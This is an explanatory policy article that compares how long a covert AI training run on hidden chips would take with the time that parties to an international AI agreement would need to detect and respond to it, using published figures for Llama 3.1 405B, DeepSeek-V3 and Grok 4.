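# Covert AI training time compared with the time needed to detect it and respond

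## The two durations and how they are compared

An agreement that limits AI training would bar its parties from training AI systems above an agreed size. No such treaty is in force, but drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, sets its limits as amounts of computation and relies on tracking AI chips to check compliance. A party could cheat by hiding some chips from inspectors (a hidden chip stock) and using them for a run that the agreement prohibits (a covert training run). How much harm this does depends on how long the violator needs to get what it wants and how long the other parties need to detect the run and respond. A year-long run would be stopped halfway if the other parties took three months to find it and another three to stop it, but it would finish if they needed two years.

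### How long a training run takes

A training run turns data into an AI model by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it performs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Thousands of specialised chips share the work. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. No run reaches peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves.

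The length of the run follows from these quantities:

training duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used the same relation to find the smallest number of chips that could complete a given run in a given time. He assumed perfect utilisation, which is cautious for an inspector because it allows for a cheat with the best possible engineering. The table converts his estimates for three language models of different sizes and two projected ones to a stock of 10,000 H100s at an illustrative 40% utilisation.

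| Model | Total FLOP | H100-days at full utilisation | Duration on 10,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 6,670 | 40 hours |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 7 days |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | 1.47 million | 1 year |
| Projected model, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | 150 million | 103 years |

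The same hidden stock can therefore be a serious threat or none, depending on the size of the training run that matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI development as work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and adds that the leading developers were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

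### From the decision to the payoff

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time between the decision to violate an agreement and the result the agreement is meant to prevent. It includes the training run and the other steps a violator has to complete.

Covert training begins with gathering chips. States that see a prohibition coming may stockpile them in advance (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), and some may hold large numbers in military data centres that they refuse to open to inspection. The chips then need a site with enough electricity and cooling. Next, developers do smaller experimental runs to settle the model's design and find faults before committing all the chips to one attempt. The final run follows, and is the only stage whose length the formula gives. The last stage is putting the model to use, because its weights confer no advantage until then.

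These stages can overlap, and a violator may be able to complete some of them legally by buying chips and building data halls before an agreement takes effect. If the violator then conceals the chips and halls when declarations are due, the violation starts with most of the slow work already done, and little may remain beyond the experiments and the training run.

Whether the experiments themselves count as a violation depends on the agreement. If it only limits the size of training runs, small experiments are legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers agreements that also restrict research, and lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, including a group aimed at covert projects. Under such agreements, there is something to detect well before the final run begins.

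### The timeliness condition

An agreement protects its parties against a covert run only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the start of a violation to a finding that other parties are willing to act on. Response time runs from that finding to an action that stops the violation or offsets it, for instance by restoring the others' lead. Subtracting response time from breakout time gives the timeliness requirement, which is the longest detection time that leaves time to respond. If breakout takes twelve months and a response takes four, a finding in month nine comes too late. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same test to a pause between two countries: the delay before detection plus the delay before the response takes effect must be shorter than the time a rival advancing in secret needs to catch up.

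The inequality assumes that both durations start at the same time. If the violator spends three months on preparations that are legal after making its decision, those months are part of its breakout time, but an inspector would have nothing to report during them. The other parties therefore also have to count those months in the time they need to detect the violation and respond.

The idea of matching the speed of inspection to the speed of cheating comes from nuclear safeguards. Shavit and Baker (2023) brought it into work on AI verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spaces its inspections of civilian nuclear facilities to catch a diversion of material before the state could finish a weapon, typically one, three or twelve months apart depending on the material. Baker argues that AI agreements need detection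 that is just as timely. When detection is weak, a party has less to fear from cheating and is less likely to be stopped. It also has more reason to cheat first, because it expects others to cheat.

Faster detection is more expensive and disruptive. In Baker's formula for sampling AI chips, the number of chips to examine each year rises in proportion to the number of inspection rounds, so moving from yearly to monthly rounds multiplies it by twelve. A more basic difficulty is that his sampling method and Shavit's both cover only chips that inspectors know about, so they miss hidden stocks. Shavit accepts that unmonitored chips limit how small a training run his system can reliably detect, and he relies on supply-chain tracking to keep that minimum size low. According to Baker, nuclear safeguards designed for declared facilities likewise repeatedly missed secret ones, although each of the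 weapons programmes involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon.

Detection requires more than suspicion. Satellite images can be ambiguous, and a document supplied by a rival's intelligence agency might be a forgery, so nuclear inspectors ask for explanations and sometimes for access. This can be slow. Baker notes that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest type of safeguards agreement. Baker and colleagues separate detection from the later step of penalising or stopping a violator, following the nuclear arrangement in which the IAEA reports apparent non-compliance and governments decide what to do. The separation matters when comparing the durations because a government may know of a violation for months before it does anything that slows the violator down.

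### Two possible deadlines

Breakout ends when the violator achieves the result that the agreement is meant to prevent, and writers on AI agreements have different results in mind.

Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent the training of any model that could cause a catastrophe, or that could help build a model that would. On that view, the deadline for detecting and stopping covert training is the end of a single training run, which may come weeks or months after the run starts.

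In Gan's model of strategic position, a secret advance becomes decisive when a research programme carries the violator up to, or far enough beyond, the point at which its rival stopped. Such a programme can take years. Getting from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months of full-speed work in his baseline scenario and 36 in a slower version. Both figures are illustrative inputs that nobody has measured, and the baseline comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also describe a leading country working in the open, so a hidden effort with fewer chips would presumably need longer.

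The number of chips affects the two deadlines differently. Under the duration formula, a violator with a quarter of the chips needs four times as long for the same run. Gan assumes diminishing returns to research, so that a quarter of the compute only halves the pace of research at a given level of capability. If his assumption is about right, keeping the hidden stock of chips small delays a large run more than it delays a research programme.

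The choice of deadline can decide whether it is possible to catch a violator in time. Suppose a response takes four months. If the deadline is the end of a three-year programme, the parties trying to catch the violator have 32 months to make a finding. If it is the end of a three-month training run, then even if they discovered the run on its first day, the response would come about a month after the model was complete. They would have to find the chips or the site before the run began, or respond faster.

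The right deadline depends largely on what a single model can do. If each run yields a modest improvement, other parties lose little when the first one finishes, and the longer deadline is sensible. But Barnett argues that a model able to do AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress simply by being run, with no second large training run to detect. The end of one run would then bring the end of the programme much closer, and the apparent slack of several years would largely disappear.

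Shavit's standard is looser than the nuclear precedent or Barnett's view would suggest. In his worked figures, he aims to catch a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. That is adequate if the purpose is to punish and deter, or if the model is dangerous only once its owner deploys it widely. It is too late if possession alone is the danger. Shavit says an inspector who wants to intervene earlier can set the detection threshold at a fraction of the prohibited size and sample chips continuously.

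### Why the end of training matters

The violator depends on a large, immobile collection of machines until the training run ends, after which it has the trained model as a file. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Even if other governments seized or destroyed all the hidden chips the day after training ended, the violator could still have a working model elsewhere.

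A violator who later decides to comply also can't easily undo the result. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions, so even a complete deletion would be hard to prove to anyone else. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Shavit had similarly argued three years earlier that once a prohibited run has produced a model, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

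Some responses can still be useful after training ends. A few chips can run only a few copies of a model at once, so a violator who wants to run millions of copies, or to have the model reason at great length on each problem, again needs large clusters, which inspectors could look for. But Baker and colleagues doubt that use has to be large-scale to be dangerous. Responding at this stage also means policing many small computers, whereas an earlier response could have disabled one large site.

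The deadline may fall somewhat before the last day of the run. Shavit observes that a model's measured error falls only slowly as compute grows, and concludes that failing to catch a run less than twice the permitted size may have limited consequences. By the same reasoning, the intermediate weights that a violator keeps when stopped halfway may be not much worse than the final ones. The other parties need to stop the run before the hidden model becomes good enough, and a large run may reach that point well before its planned end.

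### The chance of detection over time

Nobody can promise to find a covert project by a given date. A more realistic description uses a detection rate, written λ: the chance per unit of time that someone finds an ongoing violation, given that nobody has found it yet. If the rate stays constant, the chance of a finding within time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

At 5% a month over twelve months, λt is 0.6 and the chance of detection is about 45%. This is lower than the 60% you would get by adding the monthly chances, because each month's chance applies only to projects that have not yet been detected.

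Combining the detection rate with the timeliness condition gives the figure that matters to the parties, which is the chance of finding a violation early enough to complete the response before breakout. In the earlier example, with twelve months to breakout and four for the response, only findings in the first eight months count. At the same detection rate, the chance of such a finding is 33%, so about two in three violators would succeed. A quicker response raises that chance even if detection does not improve. If the response took one month, findings in the first eleven months would count and the chance would be 42%.

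In practice, the detection rate varies by stage, because a construction site and a running data centre reveal different evidence. The exponent for the whole project is then the sum of each stage's rate multiplied by its length. Nobody knows these rates, which is a harder problem. The formula also assumes that every month brings a new chance of detection, but there may be no such chance if the inspectors' methods can't detect that kind of project. In that case λ is close to zero, and a longer breakout time does little to help the other side.

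## Llama 3.1 405B repeated on a hidden chip stock

Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, can be used to test the duration formula and to estimate how long the same run would take on hidden chips. Few developers publish enough detail for this, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the size of the run, the number of chips, their speed and their failures. Meta released the model in July 2024, and the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, is about 13 times as big. A violator would also not need to repeat Meta's run, because anyone can download the finished model. The run is still a useful example because Meta measured the inputs, whereas outsiders have to infer them for most newer models.

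### Testing the formula on Meta's figures

Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Meta trained 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Meta reports.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. At that scale, each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 41% of its peak speed. The chips reached 43% of peak speed when Meta used 8,192 of them, and 38% in a later stage that trained the model on much longer passages of text.

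At 400 trillion operations per second, the formula predicts 26.4 million H100-hours, about 14% below the 30.84 million listed on Meta's model card. (The card's total of 39.3 million includes two smaller models.) Downtime probably explains most of the gap. The utilisation figures cover only the time when chips are working, and Meta's chips did useful training for a little over 90% of the elapsed time. Assuming exactly 90% raises the prediction to 29.3 million hours. Fine-tuning after the main run, which Meta's FLOP total leaves out, may explain some of the rest. Averaged over all 30.84 million hours, utilisation was about 35%.

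With all 16,384 chips working throughout, 30.84 million chip-hours would have taken 78 days. The run probably lasted longer, since Meta used only half as many chips for part of it. A 14% error is tolerable for an agreement, because the other parties are unlikely to know the size of a hidden chip stock nearly that precisely.

### Three training runs on three hidden stocks

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and still listed it as the largest known in July 2026.

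DeepSeek-V3 was a much smaller run. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the fine-tuning that followed took 5,000. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the total at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

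The table applies the duration formula to all three runs, again at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden chip stock | DeepSeek-V3 (2.9 × 10^24 FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 84 days | 3 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 8 days | 110 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 20 hours | 11 days | 145 days |

If a response takes four months, as in the earlier example, a violator with 10,000 H100s could repeat Meta's run before the response took effect, even if the other parties discovered the run on its first day. If the violator had only 1,000 H100s, the other parties would have more than two and a half years to find the run and still respond in time. For a run the size of Grok 4's, they would have over three and a half years to find a stock of 10,000 chips, but less than a month to find a stock of 100,000.

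The long durations mean that a stock is too small for the run. Nobody would plan a 40-year run, because better chips and algorithms would overtake it long before it ended.

The shortest durations are optimistic for a different reason. Meta's schedule had 1.2 million successive updates to the weights, and the chips have to exchange results at every update. Each update took almost five seconds on 16,384 chips, but finishing in 11 days would leave less than one second per update. Utilisation had already fallen from 43% to 41% when Meta doubled the number of chips, because each group of chips had less work to do between exchanges. A violator with 100,000 chips could reduce the problem by processing more text per update, but that would depart from the recipe Meta had tested.

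Building a site for that many chips also takes much longer than 11 days. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of this class usually takes one to two years to build, although xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. The training run would therefore be a small part of breakout time, unless the violator had built the site before the agreement took effect.

### How far to trust the larger and smaller estimates

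The figures for Grok 4 are much less certain than Meta's. Epoch AI separately estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. At 40% utilisation, 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 347 million hours. The two estimates agree only if utilisation was about 57%, well above anything Meta achieved. If the estimate in hours is more accurate, 100,000 H100s would need about 103 days rather than 145. Both estimates rely largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch warns are often vague.

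OpenAI's 2024 training run for GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. Working partly from satellite images of the data centre, Epoch AI directly estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and took 90 to 165 days. A leading company working in the open with a very large cluster thus seems to have needed about as long as the table gives for Grok 4 on 100,000 chips.

Larger runs than Grok 4 may well have taken place without anyone publishing an estimate. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of growth at that rate would have brought the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, which would take 100,000 H100s two years. Some important models are smaller. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 43 days on the same chips. Epoch AI also projects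 that around 30 publicly announced models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. An agreement that aims to stop models of that size has to deal with runs much shorter than the largest one.

The size of a training run can also understate how capable the resulting model is, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and judges Meta's model to be comparable or worse. The two models came out five months apart. DeepSeek saved chip-hours partly through better algorithms and partly by calculating with fewer bits per number. A violator with 1,000 chips would have needed about three and a half years to repeat Meta's run. Using DeepSeek's methods, and assuming its reported hours are accurate, the same violator could have matched or beaten the result in under four months.

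Some commentators doubted that DeepSeek had trained the model so cheaply. The 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported are at least consistent with the model's design, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts about 2.5 million from its general formulas. However, this check relies on DeepSeek's own account of how much text it used, and it covers only the final training run.

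### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the run works the first time, the data is ready, the design is already settled, and utilisation stays constant.

Routine equipment failures waste fairly little training time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of these, and it traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. One failed chip can force the whole job to restart, because all the chips work in step. Even so, Meta lost less than 10% of its training time, and its staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times. A run on 1,000 chips would have a failure about every two days if the failure rate per chip were the same. A covert operator might have more trouble replacing broken parts than Meta did.

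A more serious setback can occur when the model's error jumps suddenly and the developer has to return to an earlier saved version or start again. Meta saw few such jumps, and DeepSeek never had to go back to a saved version. But both companies had already trained several generations of models, and developers have more reason to publish a run that went well. On 10,000 H100s, a run of Llama's size would take a violator 165 days instead of 110 if it abandoned its first attempt halfway through and started again.

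The formula leaves out data preparation, which is a large job. Meta extracted text from web pages, removed duplicates in several rounds, and filtered the rest with small models trained to recognise good text. It then trained more small models on different mixtures of general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages to choose the final proportions. Most of this work does not need a large stock of AI chips, and a violator can do much of it before an agreement takes effect.

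Reinforcement learning after the main training stage has become a larger omission. In this training, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, took 0.2% of the model's training chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 258,000 H800-hours for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a later Chinese model, which used 512 chips for three weeks. That is about 50 times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning took.

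Reinforcement learning also takes longer per FLOP, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts, and chips achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when processing training text in bulk. Suppose a fifth of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, and the rest were ordinary training at 40%. On 100,000 H100s, each part would take 116 days. The total would be 231 days, compared with 145 if utilisation were 40% throughout.

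### The final run as a share of the whole effort

Experiments are by far the largest omission. DeepSeek states that its published hours exclude earlier research and the trials it ran to compare designs. Meta describes some of its own trials, in which it trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each to choose the final model's size and predict its performance. Even the largest of these would take 1,000 H100s about seven hours. If such trials were all that a developer needed, experiments would hardly affect the estimate.

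Spending data suggest that developers do far more than this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development at three companies. For OpenAI, it uses an earlier Epoch estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it takes total spending from their Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents and estimates the cost of the final runs from the size of each model. The rest of the money went on experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

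The table shows what would happen if a violator had to do everything on one hidden chip stock and divided its chip time in the same shares as these companies.

| Company | Final runs as share of R&D compute spending | Whole effort, Llama-sized run on 10,000 H100s | Whole effort, Grok 4-sized run on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |
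| MiniMax | 22.6% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Denain and Wu caution that their shares are of spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between jobs or while staff look for faults, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. This difference matters for a limit set in FLOP but matters little for duration, because companies pay for chips by the hour and a chip waiting for the next experiment is as unavailable for the final run as one that is working.

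There are better reasons to treat the multi-year totals as an upper range. The companies' spending covers whole research departments developing several products at once, and a covert project with a single aim could leave out much of that work. The shares are also rough. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents of September 2024 that include projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company was spreading some of the cost over. MiniMax's median share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, if the highly uncertain cost of one video model is left out.

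Still, all three estimates put the final run well below half of the effort, at companies whose budgets differed by a factor of 35. This suggests that a violator without a tested recipe would need its chips for much longer than the final run takes. If the agreement permits small experiments, the violator may have little to hide during that extra time, but many of the experiments at a leading company are large.

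The final run can also be a poor guide to changes in effort over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Copying a recipe or starting from open weights

A violator could skip many experiments whose results others had already published. Meta disclosed the number and size of the layers in its model, the learning rate, the schedule for increasing the amount of text per update, the proportions of each type of data and the way it divided the work among its chips. DeepSeek published similar detail. A violator using either recipe would still have to assemble trillions of tokens of text and make the software run reliably on its own machines. But it would know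 from the start that the design works, and it could begin the final run after a few trials.

A good recipe would therefore cut the time to repeat Meta's run on 10,000 H100s from years back towards 110 days, though it is hard to say how far. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from publications and rumours or train on the output of leading models. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own. Z.ai's share does not fit, as it is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the matter.

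The saving applies only to results that someone has already reached and described. An agreement would probably aim to prevent models more capable than any that exist, and these would have no published recipe. A violator could scale up a known design, as developers have often done. Meta's small trials predicted the full model's performance quite accurately on one test of scientific reasoning, which is some evidence that this approach could work. But if the advance depends on a new method, the violator has to do the experiments itself, and the longer estimates become more realistic.

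Starting from open weights saves more time, because it removes most of the main training stage as well. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B is Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama model adapted for South-East Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that the additional training took about 76,000 chip-hours, mostly on H100s. Meta's model card lists 7 million for Llama 3.1 70B, so the adaptation took about 1% as many chip-hours. A stock of 1,000 H100s could do it in a little over three days.

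Adapting a model to more languages is a modest goal, and larger gains may take more computing. MiniMax built M1 from an earlier model by first continuing ordinary training on 7.5 trillion tokens and then running reinforcement learning. M1 uses 46 billion of its weights for each token, so at six FLOP per weight per token, the first stage took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60 days on 1,000 H100s. The reinforcement learning took 258,000 chip-hours, or 11 days on 1,000 chips. The whole upgrade would therefore occupy a stock of that size for about ten weeks, which is shorter than the four-month response in the earlier example.

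An upgrade like this could also fall below a limit on the size of training runs. Even if MiniMax's chips had run at peak speed for the full three weeks, the reinforcement learning stage could not have exceeded 10^24 FLOP, about a fortieth of Meta's total. A limit set at the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B would not cover such an upgrade unless the agreement also counted the compute used to train the original model, or set a separate, lower limit for further training of existing models.

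## Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

A violator can do the same run on fewer chips for longer or on more chips for less time. The 110-day estimate for Llama 3.1 405B on 10,000 H100s becomes 220 days on 5,000 chips and 55 days on 20,000. A longer run gives the other parties more time to detect it, but a shorter one needs a larger site, which is easier to detect. Which option is riskier for the violator depends on how steeply the detection rate rises with the number of chips and on how long a response takes.

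### Exposure over the run

Suppose the detection rate grows as a power of the number of chips, N:

λ = c × N^α

The constant c reflects how good the other parties' methods are, and α how much more visible a larger stock is. With total compute fixed, the duration T is proportional to 1/N. Multiplying the rate by the duration gives the exposure, which is the exponent in the detection formula:

exposure = λ × T, which is proportional to N^(α−1)

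If α is 1, doubling the chips doubles the daily chance of detection and halves the number of days, so the exposure stays the same. Random checks of chips work this way. Baker imagined a world with 2.5 billion chips that could be used in a violation, and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a violation. They would have to examine 58,000 if the violation used 100,000 chips for a year, and 580,000 if it used 10,000, because each check would be a tenth as likely to find a chip involved in the violation.

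If α is above 1, a smaller, slower run is safer for the violator. With α = 2, halving the chips cuts the detection rate to a quarter and doubles the duration, so the exposure halves. The physical signs of a data centre may scale this way near the limit of what outsiders can recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that these signs weaken sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

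If α is below 1, the larger and faster run is safer from detection. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the chips only doubles the detection rate, while the run takes a quarter of the time. An α below 1 fits clues that depend more on a project's existence than on its size, such as an official revealing the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces, but a site with three times the chips may not need three times the staff.

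α probably varies with size. It is likely to be well above 1 at sizes where sites are just becoming recognisable, and below 1 where they are already conspicuous.

These calculations assume that all the hidden chips are at one site. Splitting a training run across many small sites could weaken limits on cluster size. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, examines countermeasures. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip to remain effective against a split run.

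### How response time favours the larger stock

If the response takes R days, findings in the last R days of the run come too late, so the exposure that matters is

timely exposure = λ × (T − R)

If the run is shorter than R, nobody can stop it once it has begun.

As an illustration, suppose the response time is 30 days and 10,000 chips have a detection rate of 1% a day. With α = 1, a stock of 30,000 chips has a detection rate of 3% a day and finishes in just under 37 days. Each stock has a 67% chance of detection over the whole run. But a finding is timely only if it comes at least 30 days before the run ends, which leaves the other parties 80 days to detect the smaller stock and fewer than seven to detect the larger one. The chance of a timely finding is therefore about 55% for the smaller stock and 18% for the larger one. The table adds other sizes and other values of α.

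| Chips | Duration | Timely finding, α = 0.5 | Timely finding, α = 1 | Timely finding, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 220 days | 74% | 61% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 110 days | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 55 days | 30% | 39% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 37 days | 11% | 18% | 45% |
| 40,000 | 28 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When α is 1 or less, adding chips always helps the violator. When α is above 1, the chance of finding the run in time is highest if the run lasts α/(α − 1) times as long as the response, which is 60 days for α = 2 and a 30-day response. The chance is lower if the run is much longer than that or too short to interrupt.

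If the response takes weeks, a large site of hidden chips can be more dangerous than a small one, even though it is easier to find. Much of the worry about hidden chips concerns small sites, because they are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten reach that conclusion, but their analysis leaves out the response. In the example, 30,000 chips would be as risky for the violator as 10,000 only if tripling the chips raised the detection rate twelvefold, which means an α of about 2.3.

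Time spent confirming a clue has the same effect as a longer response. If analysts took 20 days to turn a first sign into a finding that governments would act on, the chance against 10,000 chips would fall from 55% to 45%, and the chance against 30,000 would fall to zero. With no such delay and a faster response of ten days, the chances would rise to 63% and 55%, and the violator would gain little from the larger stock.

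### Detection before the run begins

The advantage of the larger stock depends on the other parties having no chance to find it before training starts. Suppose the violator needs P days after the agreement takes effect to prepare the site, and that the detection rate is the same during preparation as during training. Findings in the first P + T − R days now count. With α = 1, the timely exposure becomes

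timely exposure = λT + λ(P − R)

The first term is the same for every stock. The second grows with the number of chips if preparation takes longer than the response, and becomes more negative if preparation takes less time. With 60 days of preparation and a 30-day response, the chance of discovery in time is 75% for 10,000 chips and 86% for 30,000, so the larger stock is now the riskier choice. Even the 40,000-chip run, which nobody could have stopped after it began, has a 90% chance of being discovered in time.

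Larger sites probably also take longer to prepare, which makes them even riskier. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year, and that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and deployment. Those estimates are for companies that buy and build openly, so a government in a hurry might take less time and a covert buyer might take more.

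The real detection rate could be higher or lower during preparation than during training. Construction crews, deliveries and new power lines are clues that a finished site lacks, but a half-built hall may not reveal its purpose. More importantly, P may be close to zero if the violator prepared its site before the agreement took effect, in which case the earlier table applies. The declarations that parties make when they join therefore matter most for large stocks, since an undeclared large stock may leave no time to respond.

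### How far extra chips can shorten a run

So far, tripling the number of chips has cut training time to a third. This relation no longer holds on very large clusters. Developers keep additional chips busy mainly by enlarging the batch, the amount of text used for each update of the weights. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change, so the model needs fewer updates. Beyond the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that more text improves it little.

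A formula from Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2018), which *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning, describes the trade-off:

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of updates. Doubling the batch size and the number of chips from there cuts the number of updates, and therefore the duration, by only a quarter and raises total compute by half. Adding even more chips could at most halve the duration at the critical batch size.

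Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted relation as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to about 36 million tokens per batch, compared with Meta's average of about 13 million. If each chip did as much work per update as Meta's did, a batch of the critical size would keep somewhat over 40,000 chips busy, and the run would take less than four weeks.

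This is a rough guide, because *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used the relation only on runs with at most a hundredth as much data. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that for the openly published OLMo models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. A very large cluster would therefore be partly wasted early in a run. The paper also found that some developers have room to speed up. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training matched the original result for a model of 1 billion weights with 43% fewer updates.

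Each failure also wastes more chip time on a larger cluster, because it stops more chips. The total number of failures in a run stays about the same, since it depends on chip-hours. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop roughly every half hour. Meta lost at most about 17 minutes per interruption, and at 17 minutes each, the larger cluster would waste about 40% of its time. Companies do train on clusters approaching that size, so they have presumably learned to recover faster. Communication between chips also takes up time, as the fall in utilisation on Meta's larger cluster showed.

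A violator could still finish a Llama-sized run within a 30-day response time, because 40,000 chips would be enough without much loss of efficiency. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 480,000 H100s at 40% utilisation to finish in 30 days. Few parties could hide that many chips, so the danger of a run finishing before the response comes mainly from smaller runs.

### The longest sensible run

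At the other extreme, a violator could train on very few chips for a very long time, but a run started later with better chips and methods might overtake theirs. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to derive an upper limit on training duration.

They consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants as much computation as possible by a deadline. The computation a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g, so a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline D performs an amount proportional to

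e^(gS) × (D − S)

Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives D − S = 1/g. If a run lasts longer than 1/g, the developer would have done better to start it later. This limit depends on what improves during the wait.

| What improves during the wait | Growth rate g, per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
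| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and algorithms, later estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Algorithms only, later estimate | 1.10 | 10.9 months |

The first four rows come from Sevilla and colleagues. In May 2026 they added a case in which all three factors improve and the developer keeps adding newly bought chips to the run, which gives 10.2 months. The fifth row is a separate update by Epoch AI, which assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money. Its range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI also found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit around 2027.

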